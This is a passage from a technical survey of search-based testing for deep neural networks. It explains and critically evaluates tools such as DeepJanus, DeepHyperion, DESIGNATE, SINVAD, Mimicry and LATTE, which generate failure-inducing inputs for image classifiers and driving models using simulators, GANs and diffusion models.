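DeepJanus selects pairs with a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, favouring those that no other pair beats on both scores. It saves a boundary pair if it is far enough from every saved pair. Otherwise, it compares the new pair with the nearest saved one and keeps the pair whose two members are closer together. It also replaces some of the weakest pairs with new ones, preferably from seeds that haven't yet produced a result.

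Riccio and Tonella compared good and deliberately poor versions of each model. The good driving network was trained on 30 varied roads, and the poor one on a single wavy road. They judged which roads a car should manage by American highway guidelines, which recommend a bend radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 miles per hour. Of the failing roads, 56 of 229 met the guideline for the poor network, but only 1 of 142 did for the good one, and its bend radius was just 11 centimetres above the minimum.

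The frontier shows that the good network fails almost entirely on bends sharper than the guideline allows. A plain list of failures, 142 for one network and 229 for the other, would hide most of the difference between them. The frontier is useful for safety work because the international standard ISO/PAS 21448 calls for developers of driving systems to identify unsafe situations and show that these are sufficiently implausible. The contrast was weaker for digits, where people recognised the original digit in 69 of the good classifier's 90 failing images, compared with 82 of 90 for the poor one.

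A guideline for road design is an imperfect limit, since some existing roads probably have sharper bends than it allows. The tests also varied only the shape of the road, so they don't show how either network performs in rain, in traffic or with worn lane markings.

Riccio and Tonella also summarized each frontier by its average distance from a simple reference input, such as a straight road. This average is much less informative than the pairs. It was 10.60 for a digit classifier with 99.11% accuracy and 10.33 for one with 84.34%. For the failing roads, it was 57.2 and 55.6, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

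### A map of failures

DeepJanus produces varied pairs, but the tester still has to work out what the failures have in common. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab et al., 2021) arranges the tests on a map whose axes are features people can understand, such as the boldness of a digit and the number of gaps in its strokes. Each cell holds the input with those features that comes closest to making the model fail or, if any do make it fail, the one that does so by the widest margin.

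DeepHyperion, their tool, adapts a method from evolutionary computing called MAP-Elites. It places a varied set of seeds on the map, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random and slightly alters its input. It measures each feature $f_i$ of the new input and calculates its position on the map:

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i f_i \rfloor$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ sets the width of the cells. If boldness is the number of bright pixels and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a digit with 134 bright pixels goes into column 13. Any new input can fill an empty cell. If a cell already holds a 5 with a confidence margin of 0.40, a new 5 with a margin of 0.15 replaces it, and one with a margin of −0.20 could then replace that. Picking cells at random keeps the search from concentrating on the worst failure.

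People have to choose the features. For digits, three of the researchers looked at sample images and agreed on four: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a formula that matched their ratings of each one. The best formulas had correlations with the ratings of 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for rotation, so the axis labelled "rotation" only roughly matches what a person would call rotation. The researchers dropped smoothness because its best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 and they agreed with each other on just 66% of the images.

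The finished map can show which combinations of features tend to go with failure. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated inputs that failed. They marked a cell as high-risk if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With a 95% interval, 18 failures out of 20 would qualify, but 9 out of 10 wouldn't, because the lower end is about 0.60.

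The experiments used images of the digit 5, and the classifier was very likely to fail on thin, left-leaning ones. A developer could collect more examples of such handwriting. But this failure rate comes from inputs that a search had already pushed towards failure, so it is not the rate on real handwriting. The classifier also often failed on bold 5s when part of the stroke closed into a loop. It may be right in these cases, because such a shape could pass for a 6 or a 9, as Zohdinasab and colleagues note.

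The maps for roads used features of the road and features of the drive, such as how much the steering angle varied. The map based only on the number of turns and the sharpest bend had no high-risk region. Clear high-risk regions appeared on two maps that included the car's average position in its lane. A car that drives near the edge of its lane is already close to failing by definition, so this result explains less than it seems to.

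DeepHyperion found many more failures than the tools it was compared with. In an hour of testing on digits, it averaged between 1,163 and 7,292 failures, depending on the map, while DLFuzz averaged 111 and DeepJanus 43. In ten hours of driving tests, it averaged 140 to 213 failures, while DeepJanus averaged 5. These totals favour DeepHyperion because DeepJanus discards failures that resemble ones it has saved. Counting the map cells that contain a failure is a fairer measure of variety, and on one driving map DeepHyperion filled about 53 such cells and DeepJanus about 5. This count still favours DeepHyperion, which is designed to fill the map. The experiments didn't measure how many of the failing digits a person could still read as a 5.

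Later tools address some of these limits. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes DeepAtash, which searches for failures in a part of the map that the tester chooses. This helps when a system in use starts to receive inputs that were rare during development. A driving version, DeepAtash-LR, trains a surrogate, a fast model that predicts how a drive will go, to avoid simulating unpromising roads. This saves time because one simulated drive can take several minutes, whereas classifying a digit image takes milliseconds. DeepTheia takes its features from a neural network, so testers don't have to choose them by hand, and alters images with a diffusion model.

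Whether developers find such maps helpful is less certain. Zohdinasab showed software engineering experts several kinds of explanation for failures, including feature maps and highlighted parts of the input. In 28% of cases, the experts found none of them useful.

### From simulated to realistic images

A car that leaves its lane in a simulator is better evidence of danger than a wrong steering angle predicted from one photograph, but the simulator may still have caused the failure. Its surfaces may be too plain or its streets too uniform, and the network may fail only because it was never trained on computer-generated images. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, cite earlier studies in which simulated and real-world tests gave different results for a system's reliability.

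DESIGNATE uses a GAN to make simulated images look like photographs. It was used to test a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The search chooses a position and direction for the car in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft. AirSim produces a mask, a picture in which each colour stands for one kind of object. A GAN called Pix2PixHD, trained on real photographs of European streets and their masks, generates a street scene from the AirSim mask. The network then labels the generated scene, and the mask serves as the correct answer.

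The score for cars is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of car pixels that the network labels as car, $FP$ the number of other pixels that it labels as car, and $FN$ the number of car pixels that it misses. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 800 of them as car, along with 200 pixels of road, the IoU is 800/1,200, or 0.67. DESIGNATE searches for scenes that have a low IoU and differ from those it has already saved.

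The search could easily exploit mistakes by the GAN. If the GAN leaves out a car that is in the mask, the network correctly finds no car but still scores 0. DESIGNATE therefore discards a scene if the network's IoU is more than 0.1 lower on the GAN's image than on the original simulator image. This filter can also remove real failures, since the realistic image may be harder for the network even when the GAN made no mistake. It can also keep a scene with a missing car if the network did badly on both images.

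Attaoui and colleagues ran the same experiment with a network that labels sand, soil and rock in pictures of Mars, using a simpler simulator they had built themselves. The table gives median scores, averaged over all classes for Mars. A low score on generated images means either that the search found harder inputs or that it produced worse images. The team tested the retrained networks on real photographs that were not in the training data.

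| Method | Streets: generated | Streets: real, after retraining | Mars: generated | Mars: real, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 0.82 | – | 0.44 |
| More training on the original data | – | 0.84 | – | 0.47 |
| Random settings, GAN images | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
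| DeepJanus, simulator images | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus, GAN images | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the Mars case, the search over plain simulator images appeared best at finding failures, with a median of 0.32. But retraining on those images gave the worst result of any generated set, below even extra training on the original data, so counting failures alone would have led a tester to the wrong method. Many of the failures probably came from the crude graphics and taught the network little about real rocks.

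On street photographs, retraining with DESIGNATE's images helped most with the hardest cases. It raised the network's 5th-percentile score from 0 to 0.34, while every other method left it at 0. On Mars images, it raised the median from 0.44 to 0.53, but the 75th percentile fell from 0.77 to 0.69. The 75th percentile also fell for every other retrained network.

Attaoui and colleagues' results support adding a GAN to DESIGNATE, but DeepJanus did no better in retraining with GAN images than with plain ones. They still conclude that testers should always add a GAN to this kind of search. They suggest that the GAN removes distant cars because its training photographs contain hardly any cars that cover only a few pixels. Removing cars makes the scenes easier and means the mask can mark a car that isn't in the picture.

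TACTIC uses another GAN to change the weather in real photographs. Attaoui and colleagues could see no cars in its images of rain and daytime snow, so the network's median score of about 0.10 on those images reflects the GAN's mistakes rather than the network's.

At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's street images had an IoU of 0, and the paper doesn't report a human count of how many actually contained the cars in their masks. The improvement on real photographs suggests that many of the images were valid. But the GAN changes only a scene's appearance, so AirSim's streets, which resemble American residential areas, keep their layout even when their surfaces look European. These experiments also scored images individually, so they don't show whether a low IoU would have led to a crash.

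### Searching without correct labels

DESIGNATE needs a simulator that produces masks, but many simulators don't. PANGU, a detailed space simulator that the European Space Agency uses, can draw a planet's surface but can't label its rocks. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) presents ORBIT, a tool that replaces the IoU with four scores that need no labels.

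The flip score uses a metamorphic relation. The network labels an image and its mirror image, the program mirrors the first output, and the score measures how well the two outputs agree. If they differ, at least one is wrong. The noise score compares the network's outputs before and after the program adds random noise to the image. Before using these scores, Attaoui and Pastore trained the network for a while on flipped or noisy images, so that the outputs wouldn't disagree simply because the network hadn't been trained on such images.

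The surprise score uses surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual the network's activations are. The dropout score measures how much the network's outputs vary across five runs, each with different neurons switched off at random.

Attaoui and Pastore tested all four on the Mars network. In this comparison, every method used DESIGNATE's GAN, so only the search worked without labels. The last two columns give results on real photographs after retraining.

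| Search guided by | Median on generated images | Hardest 5% after retraining | Median after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Correct labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

The flip score did slightly better at finding hard images than the correct labels did. In a random pair with one image from each set, the flip image has the lower score about 55% of the time. The flip score can't detect an error that the network repeats in the mirror image, such as calling the same rock "sand" in both.

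Dropout was hardly better than random settings. The published formula may explain this. It gives higher values to images on which the network is less certain, but the search minimizes it. If the program used the formula as printed, it would have favored images on which the network was confident.

For retraining, the label-free scores raised the median by at most one point over random settings. Their advantage was larger on the hardest images, 0.19 to 0.21 compared with 0.11. But extra training on the original photographs alone reached 0.17, so the generated images accounted for only a little of that improvement.

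Attaoui and Pastore then removed the last use of labels by switching to CycleGAN, which turns a simulator image directly into a realistic one. The medians after retraining were 0.50 or 0.51, about the same as before. All these results come from one network and one simulator. If the simulator produces no masks, an engineer would also have to label each chosen image by hand before retraining, and the flip search produced about 740 images per run.

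Missing labels may become more common as testers replace simulators with generative models. Attaoui and Pastore consider it infeasible to get both a landscape and a matching mask from a diffusion model, and they suggest guiding such a search with label-free scores.

A learned world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's actions, would replace even more of the simulator. It lets a driving system steer through scenes that no one has modelled in 3D. Unless the world model also predicts where the lane and the other cars are, the tester has no exact distance from which to compute a margin. The model's mistakes can also build up during a drive. If a parked van disappears between two frames and the car drives through the empty space, the tester can't tell whether the car would have hit the van.

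## Search in the latent space of a generative model

DeepJanus needs an explicit model of the input, which is not available for complex photographs, and a simulator covers only the scenes that someone has built. A generative model learns a compressed description of images from examples, and a tester can search over these descriptions. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) proposed doing this with a variational autoencoder, so that the search covers plausible images rather than every possible grid of pixels.

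### Latent vectors compared with pixels

A latent vector usually contains far fewer numbers than the image generated from it. For ImageNet photographs, Maryam and colleagues used a GAN with 128 latent numbers, while the classifier under test takes 150,528 pixel values. But some latent spaces are large, such as Stable Diffusion's, where a vector has 16,384 numbers, about 21 times the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

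The more important difference is in what the vectors produce. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, illustrate this by mixing two images, $i_0$ and $i_1$, in two ways:

$$\text{pixels: } (1-t)\,i_0 + t\,i_1 \qquad\qquad \text{latent vectors: } D\big((1-t)\,E(i_0) + t\,E(i_1)\big)$$

$E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder and $t$ sets the proportions of the mixture. Mixing the latent vectors of a 7 and a 9 half and half tends to give a single digit with a shape between the two, whereas mixing their pixels gives an image with both digits faintly visible.

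They also searched for images with a chosen surprise score. The pixel search produced noisy digits or plain static, while the latent search reached the same score with images that looked like handwriting.

The generator also limits the search. Kang and colleagues note that a model trained on few faces from one ethnic group will rarely generate such faces, so the search will probably miss failures on them. Reconstructing an image can also alter it, so some predictions change before the search has modified anything. They tested a classifier on photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and its accuracy fell from 67.4% before reconstruction to 59.5% after an advanced autoencoder encoded and decoded the images, and to 32.6% with a simple autoencoder.

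A latent space constrains how an image looks, but it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same during a search. The same space contains both 9s and 4s, so a search can move from a 9 to a 4 through clean, plausible digits.

Kang and colleagues argue that if a search is confined to realistic images, and the classifier labels most of those correctly, the search can find errors only on images that people also find ambiguous. People did rate SINVAD's digits as more confusing than digits altered by pixel attacks. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the search space is realistic, but images with no clear label make poor tests.

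### The search loop

The genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues looks for a negative score, where the score is the confidence in the expected class minus the highest confidence in any other. It mutates a latent vector $z$ by adding noise:

$$z' = z + \delta\,\varepsilon$$

Each number in $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and $\delta$ sets the size of the step.

This example uses invented numbers. The latent vector has two numbers, the program allows values from −2 to 2, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The seed is a 9, and "4" is always the runner-up. Each round keeps the best two vectors and adds new ones.

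| Round | New picture | Latent vector | Confidence in "9" | Confidence in "4" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Seed | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1 | A | (1.2, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 1 | B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 1 | C | (1.5, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | D | (1.1, −0.3) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | E | (1.7, −0.6) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 | F | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
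| 3 | G | (2.0, −1.0) | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.07 |
| 3 | H | (1.5, 0.9) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

After the first round, the program keeps C and D. Crossover joins C's first number to D's second, giving (1.5, −0.3), and adding noise of (0.2, −0.3) produces E. F comes from D's first number and C's second. E and C now have the lowest scores, so they become the parents of the third round. C's first number and E's second give (1.5, −0.6), and noise moves this to (2.1, −1.0). The first number is outside the permitted range, so the program resets it to 2.0, a step called clamping. The classifier labels the result, G, as "4", so the search stops. If increasing the first number also opens the loop of the 9, G may really be a 4.

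Maryam and colleagues clamp each number in the latent vector to the range observed during the generator's training, which their preliminary experiments showed was essential for valid images. But clamping each number separately doesn't keep the vector's length within its usual range. A vector of 100 standard normal numbers typically has a length of about 10. If all 100 were 3, which might well be within the permitted range, the length would be 30, and the generator would not have been trained on such vectors.

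The initial step size also affects how often the search finds a failure. Maryam and colleagues tried initial steps of a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the range of latent values. On digits from the VAE, the search found a failure from all 99 seeds with the larger step but from only 4 with the smaller one, even though the program doubles the step whenever progress stalls.

### Working back towards the seed

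SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm too, but it looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. For a seed image $i_0$ and a classifier $N$, the score to minimise is

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(i) = N(i_0) \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SINVAD creates its first candidates by adding standard normal noise to the seed's latent vector, which has 400 numbers for digits. The candidates need to be far enough from the seed for some of them to change the prediction, because an image that doesn't change it gets an infinite score, the worst possible, however close it comes to doing so. Among candidates that do change the prediction, SINVAD ranks those closer to the seed higher, so one at a distance of 4 beats one at a distance of 6. It also resets some of the numbers to the seed's values at random, which concentrates the changes on the numbers that matter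 most.

The final images are very close to the classifier's decision boundary. For digits, the average gap between its two highest confidence scores was 0.06, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images.

Kang and colleagues also used the search to find mistakes in training data. They deliberately mixed up some training labels between pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, and trained a network at each level of mixing. They then used a version of SINVAD to try to turn images of one digit into images that the network labelled as the other. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the amount of mixing correlated more strongly with the increase in the search's success rate (0.877) than with the error rate on ordinary test images (0.525).

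Ambiguous images are less of a problem in this experiment because running the same search on a network trained on clean labels provides a baseline. If the search turns 0s into 1s more often on the other network, the difference probably comes from the network. But a tester with a suspect dataset seldom has a clean version to compare it with.

### Changing the generator's inner layers

SINVAD alters the decoder's input vector. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) also alters the activations inside the generator, a method known as feature perturbation. The seeds are new images from BigGAN, a large conditional GAN trained on ImageNet, so each has a label even though it doesn't come from a dataset.

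BigGAN builds the image through a series of layers. If $g_i$ is layer $i$ and $o_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before it, the method adds a perturbation $p_i$:

$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i$$

Early layers tend to control objects and their arrangement, and later ones control edges, colours and surfaces. Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of 18 layers, so the edits affect high-level features such as shape and position.

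This is a white-box method that follows gradients through both the classifier and the generator. All the perturbations start at zero. To make the classifier choose a specific wrong class $t$ by a margin of at least $c$, the program lowers

$$L(p) = \max_{y \neq t} f_y(x) - f_t(x) + c$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the confidence in class $y$. Suppose the seed is a castle, $t$ is "palace" and $c$ is 0.3. Confidences of 0.50 in "palace" and 0.40 in "castle" give $L = 0.20$, so the search continues even though the prediction has changed. At 0.70 and 0.20, $L$ is −0.20 and the search stops. The margin rules out images on which the classifier is almost undecided, but people may still agree with the classifier that the building is a palace.

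Dunn and colleagues limit the total size of the perturbations so that each test is more likely to keep its seed's label. In their earlier experiments with people, about 80% of the tests did. They consider this rate high enough to reveal faults. That may be true when a tester looks through the images for a pattern, but the rate would be too low for counting errors without a human check.

They also planted faults in classifiers to test their method. They report that it found planted faults, as well as new ones in existing ImageNet classifiers, that other methods missed. For example, a classifier with a planted fault might tell castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Methods limited to small pixel changes can't test for this fault directly, because such changes can't turn a clear sky cloudy.

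### Covering combinations of latent features

CIT4DNN chooses inputs by combinatorial testing, without relying on the model's outputs. Software engineers use this method when a program has too many settings to try every combination.

Suppose a latent vector has three numbers and the tester divides each one's range into "low" and "high". There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

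| Test | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | High | High | Low |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. A table with this property is called a covering array, and the number of rows it saves compared with listing every combination grows quickly as the vector gets longer.

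In their survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues describe how CIT4DNN applies combinatorial testing to a VAE. CIT4DNN divides the latent space into regions of equal density, which contain equal shares of the generator's distribution. It then builds a covering array, with a radial constraint on how far vectors lie from the centre of the space, and draws test inputs from each combination. It aims to cover varied features, including rare combinations. Guo and colleagues warn that such methods can have difficulty keeping images meaningful.

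*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN may miss failures because it looks for rare inputs rather than the model's weaknesses. This criticism is fair if the goal is to find many failures quickly. But a systematic method can find weaknesses that a guided search misses, for instance because the search stopped at an easier failure. The share of CIT4DNN's inputs that fail can't be used to estimate the failure rate in use, because the method deliberately includes more rare inputs than a user would encounter.

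### Mixing two pictures

Mimicry searches towards one particular rival class. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built it on StyleGAN, a type of GAN that gives more control over separate features. StyleGAN first uses an extra network to turn a random vector into an intermediate vector $w$ with several layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four textures and finer structure, and the last ones mostly colour.

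The program draws a seed and checks that the classifier recognises it. If the classifier's second choice for a 5 is "6", Mimicry generates examples of 6s and mixes their features into the seed. For each layer $k$, the mixture is

$$w'_k = \kappa_k\, w_{0,k} + (1 - \kappa_k)\, w_{g,k}$$

where $w_0$ is the seed's vector, $w_g$ is the target's and $\kappa_k$ is the weight on the seed. An evolutionary algorithm called AGE-MOEA-2 looks for weights that make the classifier's confidences in the two classes as equal as possible.

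The choice of layers to mix determines how the picture changes. For example, if the seed is a blue car and the target is a white truck, setting $\kappa$ to 1 for the shape layers and 0 for the colour layers should produce a white car, so the label still holds. If $\kappa$ is low for the shape layers, the car may turn into a truck. Either kind of change can produce equal confidences, so a person still has to check the result.

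Weißl and colleagues report that Mimicry got closer to decision boundaries than DeepJanus and SINVAD on five image datasets, and produced valid images more often. Choosing a likely rival class saves effort because the search doesn't have to consider every class, but similar classes are also the ones people are most likely to confuse.

### One step towards another class

Mimicry refines each picture over many rounds. LATTE, the tool that Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, makes only one change per picture. It encodes a seed and an example from another class, called an anchor, and moves the seed's vector part of the way towards the anchor:

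$$z' = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}})$$

The default for $E$ is 3, so the new vector is 70% seed and 30% anchor. LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, a version of the VAE with a fixed codebook of latent patterns (512 in LATTE). Before decoding, it replaces each part of the new vector with the nearest pattern in the codebook, which helps keep the image plausible.

The classifier's outputs don't affect the choice of anchors or the step length, so LATTE is a sampling method rather than a feedback-guided search. Duan and colleagues compared it with two guided tools, using 100 seeds that each classifier had labelled correctly and giving every method 10,000 tests per seed. The table shows averages over ten runs. "Drift" is the average distance between a test image and its seed.

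| Method | Seeds with a failure, six classifiers | Failures, digits (LeNet-4) | Failures, ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Drift, MNIST | Drift, CIFAR-10 | Drift, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 29–44% | 322 | 815 | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 98–99% | 2,451 | 5,429 | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| LATTE | 100% | 2,982 | 6,284 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |

LATTE did best on every measure here and was also the fastest. On LeNet-4, its reported time for 10,000 tests was 8.7 seconds, compared with 11.8 for SINVAD and 38.3 for Mimicry.

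The share of seeds with a failure is a weak measure of the difference between LATTE and Mimicry. With 10,000 tests per seed, a method that finds a failure in only one test in 1,000 will almost certainly find at least one from every seed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure saturates. SINVAD's low share may be partly due to its settings, since the step size mattered a lot in the similar VAE search by Maryam and colleagues.

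The failure counts are harder to interpret because the reported figures conflict. With 100 seeds and 10,000 tests per seed, each method would have run a million tests, and LATTE's 2,982 failures would be 0.3% of them. But the paper also gives the total as 10,000, which would make the rate 30%. The main comparison also lists 2,875 failures for another digit classifier, LeNet-5, while the comparison of step sizes gives more than 4,300 for the same classifier and step size. The ranking of the methods may hold, but the figures are too inconsistent to give a precise failure rate.

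In this experiment, a test counts as a failure if the classifier's prediction differs from its prediction on the seed. LATTE moves every test towards another class, so some of the changed predictions may be correct. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed prediction is not necessarily a semantic error, and they treat it as a sign that the classifier is unstable.

They offer the drift scores as evidence that the images stay close to their seeds. The scores come from DINOv2, a large vision model that turns each image into a vector $\phi(x)$. Drift is the cosine distance between the two vectors:

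$$d = 1 - \frac{\phi(x_{\text{seed}}) \cdot \phi(x_{\text{test}})}{\|\phi(x_{\text{seed}})\|\,\|\phi(x_{\text{test}})\|}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The scores vary widely from image to image, with standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.07, so the ranges for the different methods overlap considerably.

Low drift also doesn't show that an image has kept its label. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 changes few pixels and can turn it into a 9. The experiment has no threshold separating drift that keeps the label from drift that changes it, and the five measures in this comparison don't include human labels. In the VAE search by Maryam and colleagues, only 36 of the 99 digit failures were true misclassifications, and LATTE's share could be higher or lower.

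Reconstruction by the VQ-VAE can also change the classifier's predictions. A useful control would decode each seed without moving it ($E = 0$) and count how often the prediction changed, but Duan and colleagues tried only values of $E$ from 1 to 5. Larger steps led to more failures and more drift, which rose to about 0.29 on LeNet-5's digits at $E = 5$. They chose $E = 3$ because the number of failures levelled off around there.

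In a second experiment, an image counted as a failure if two classifiers disagreed on it. Each method generated 10,000 images per dataset. On small pictures of clothing, the classifiers disagreed on 676 of SINVAD's images, 2,696 of CIT4DNN's and 4,726 of LATTE's. Both classifiers were over 92% accurate on ordinary test images, so LATTE's 47% disagreement rate shows that its images are unusually difficult for them. The images may also be difficult for people, since two good classifiers can reasonably disagree about a picture that is part shirt and part coat.

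### Staying closer to the average picture

Many GANs have a control called truncation that makes images more typical. It moves a latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

At $\psi = 1$, nothing changes. At $\psi = 0.6$, a number that was 1.0 above its average is only 0.6 above it. The images usually become cleaner but also more alike.

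Merabishvili and colleagues measured this trade-off with a method based on Mimicry. For each truncated seed, a binary search looks for the smallest amount of a rival class that changes the prediction while keeping the image very similar to the seed. Two people then judged whether each resulting image was a valid example of the seed's class, which checked both its label and its general plausibility. The table shows the results for 25 digits at each setting. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between the accepted images, measured with LPIPS.

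| Truncation | Accepted out of 25 | Share accepted | Diversity | Seeds tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\psi = 1$) | 11 | 44% | 0.194 | 504 |
| $\psi = 0.9$ | 12 | 48% | 0.224 | 518 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 16 | 64% | 0.215 | 461 |
| $\psi = 0.7$ | 14 | 56% | 0.190 | 549 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 | 80% | 0.152 | 455 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 17 | 68% | 0.143 | 448 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 60% | 0.252 | 161 |

At $\psi = 0.6$, the accepted share was 80%, compared with 44% without truncation, and diversity was about a fifth lower. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 61% to 91% with truncation and 27% to 63% without. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried several settings, and the best result from several small samples tends to overstate the true value. The results support some truncation on digits, but they don't establish that 0.6 is better than 0.5 or 0.8.

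The benefit of truncation also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 photographs, people accepted 13 out of 25 without truncation and 17 out of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. On clothing, they already accepted 23 out of 25 without truncation, so there was little to improve.

The adaptive version lowers $\psi$ separately for each seed, and only until the image passes an automatic check. On digits, it needed about 11 seeds for each accepted failure, compared with 23 at a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 and 46 without truncation. Twelve of its 15 accepted images came from seeds that the program would otherwise have discarded. Its diversity was also the highest in the table, probably because it doesn't truncate seeds whose images already pass. The fixed setting may still be better for a tester who can generate images with little compute but has to pay people to check them, since people accepted 80% of its images and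 only 60% of the adaptive ones.

Truncation can also find failures on its own. In a variant called first-flip, the program lowers $\psi$ step by step until the prediction changes, without mixing in a rival class. People accepted 19 of 25 digits and all 25 clothing images, and the program tried only 93 seeds for the clothing. Because first-flip moves images toward the average picture, it can find errors on fairly typical images, but it moves away from the unusual handwriting that a small test set is most likely to lack.

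## Steering diffusion models and choosing a generator

A diffusion model is slower than a GAN, but it gives a tester more ways to influence the result. The tester can change the prompt, the starting noise, or the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. A tester with access to the model's layers can also attach a second network that adjusts each denoising step.

### Where a tester can intervene

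Changing the prompt requires no access to the model's internals. It works well for tests that people can describe in words, such as the driving requirements of Mozumder and colleagues. But a prompt such as "a pizza" fits many different pictures, and adding words gives little control over the details that might confuse a classifier.

With the prompt fixed, different starting noise produces a different picture. Maryam and colleagues apply their genetic algorithm to this noise, changing it a little in each round. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, argue that repeated changes eventually damage the images. A diffusion model learns to start from noise in which each number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Adding more noise with step sizes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ raises the variance to

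$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_i^2$$

Stable Diffusion starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers, so even a small increase in their variance matters. The squared length of the vector averages 16,384, and 99% of vectors stay below about 16,800. If the variance rises by 2.6%, about half of them will exceed that limit. The generator may then produce a damaged image, and the search will keep it if the classifier gets it wrong.

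It is less clear how often this happens. In a simulation by Weissl and colleagues, more than half of the vectors were outside the usual range by the time a typical search ended. But their formula treats the step size as the variance of the added noise, whereas Maryam and colleagues use it as the standard deviation. For a step of 0.01, the variance is 0.01 under the first formula and 0.0001 under the second. If the simulation follows the printed formula, it greatly overstates the drift, although some drift can still build up because the search doubles its step when progress stalls. A tester can prevent this by shrinking the old vector slightly before adding noise, which keeps the variance at 1:

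$$z' = \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\; z + \delta\,\varepsilon$$

The guidance scale $s$ works during the refinement steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image with the prompt ($\varepsilon_p$) and without it ($\varepsilon_0$), then combines the two:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_0 + s\,(\varepsilon_p - \varepsilon_0)$$

If the estimates for one number are 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it, a scale of 1.4 gives 0.34 and a scale of 3.5 gives 0.55. A higher scale ties the image more closely to the prompt but reduces variety. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to create seeds and 1.4 during the search. They say these settings encourage variety in the seeds and keep labels stable during the search, but their own description of the scale implies the opposite. The lower setting may have contributed to the lost labels in their results.

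A second network offers finer control. ControlNet, a widely used design, copies some of the diffusion model's layers and adds the output of each copy to that of the original:

$$z_j = F_j(z_{j-1}) + \gamma\, G_j(z_{j-1}, c)$$

$F_j$ is a fixed original layer, and $G_j$ is its trainable copy. The control signal $c$ might be a map showing where the road and the cars should appear, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Developers normally train the copies on images paired with such signals, but a tester looking for unknown failures has no examples of those failures to train on.

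### Steering with the tested model's predictions

HyNeA, the tool by Weissl and colleagues, avoids the need for paired examples by training the added network separately for each test. It uses the predictions of the model under test as the control signal:

1. The diffusion model generates an image from random noise, such as a picture of a pizza. HyNeA checks that the model under test recognises the pizza.
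2. HyNeA sets a wrong class as the target.
3. It reshapes the model's prediction to fit the latent image and feeds it to the added network, which initially has no effect.
4. The diffusion model generates the image again, and the model under test classifies it.
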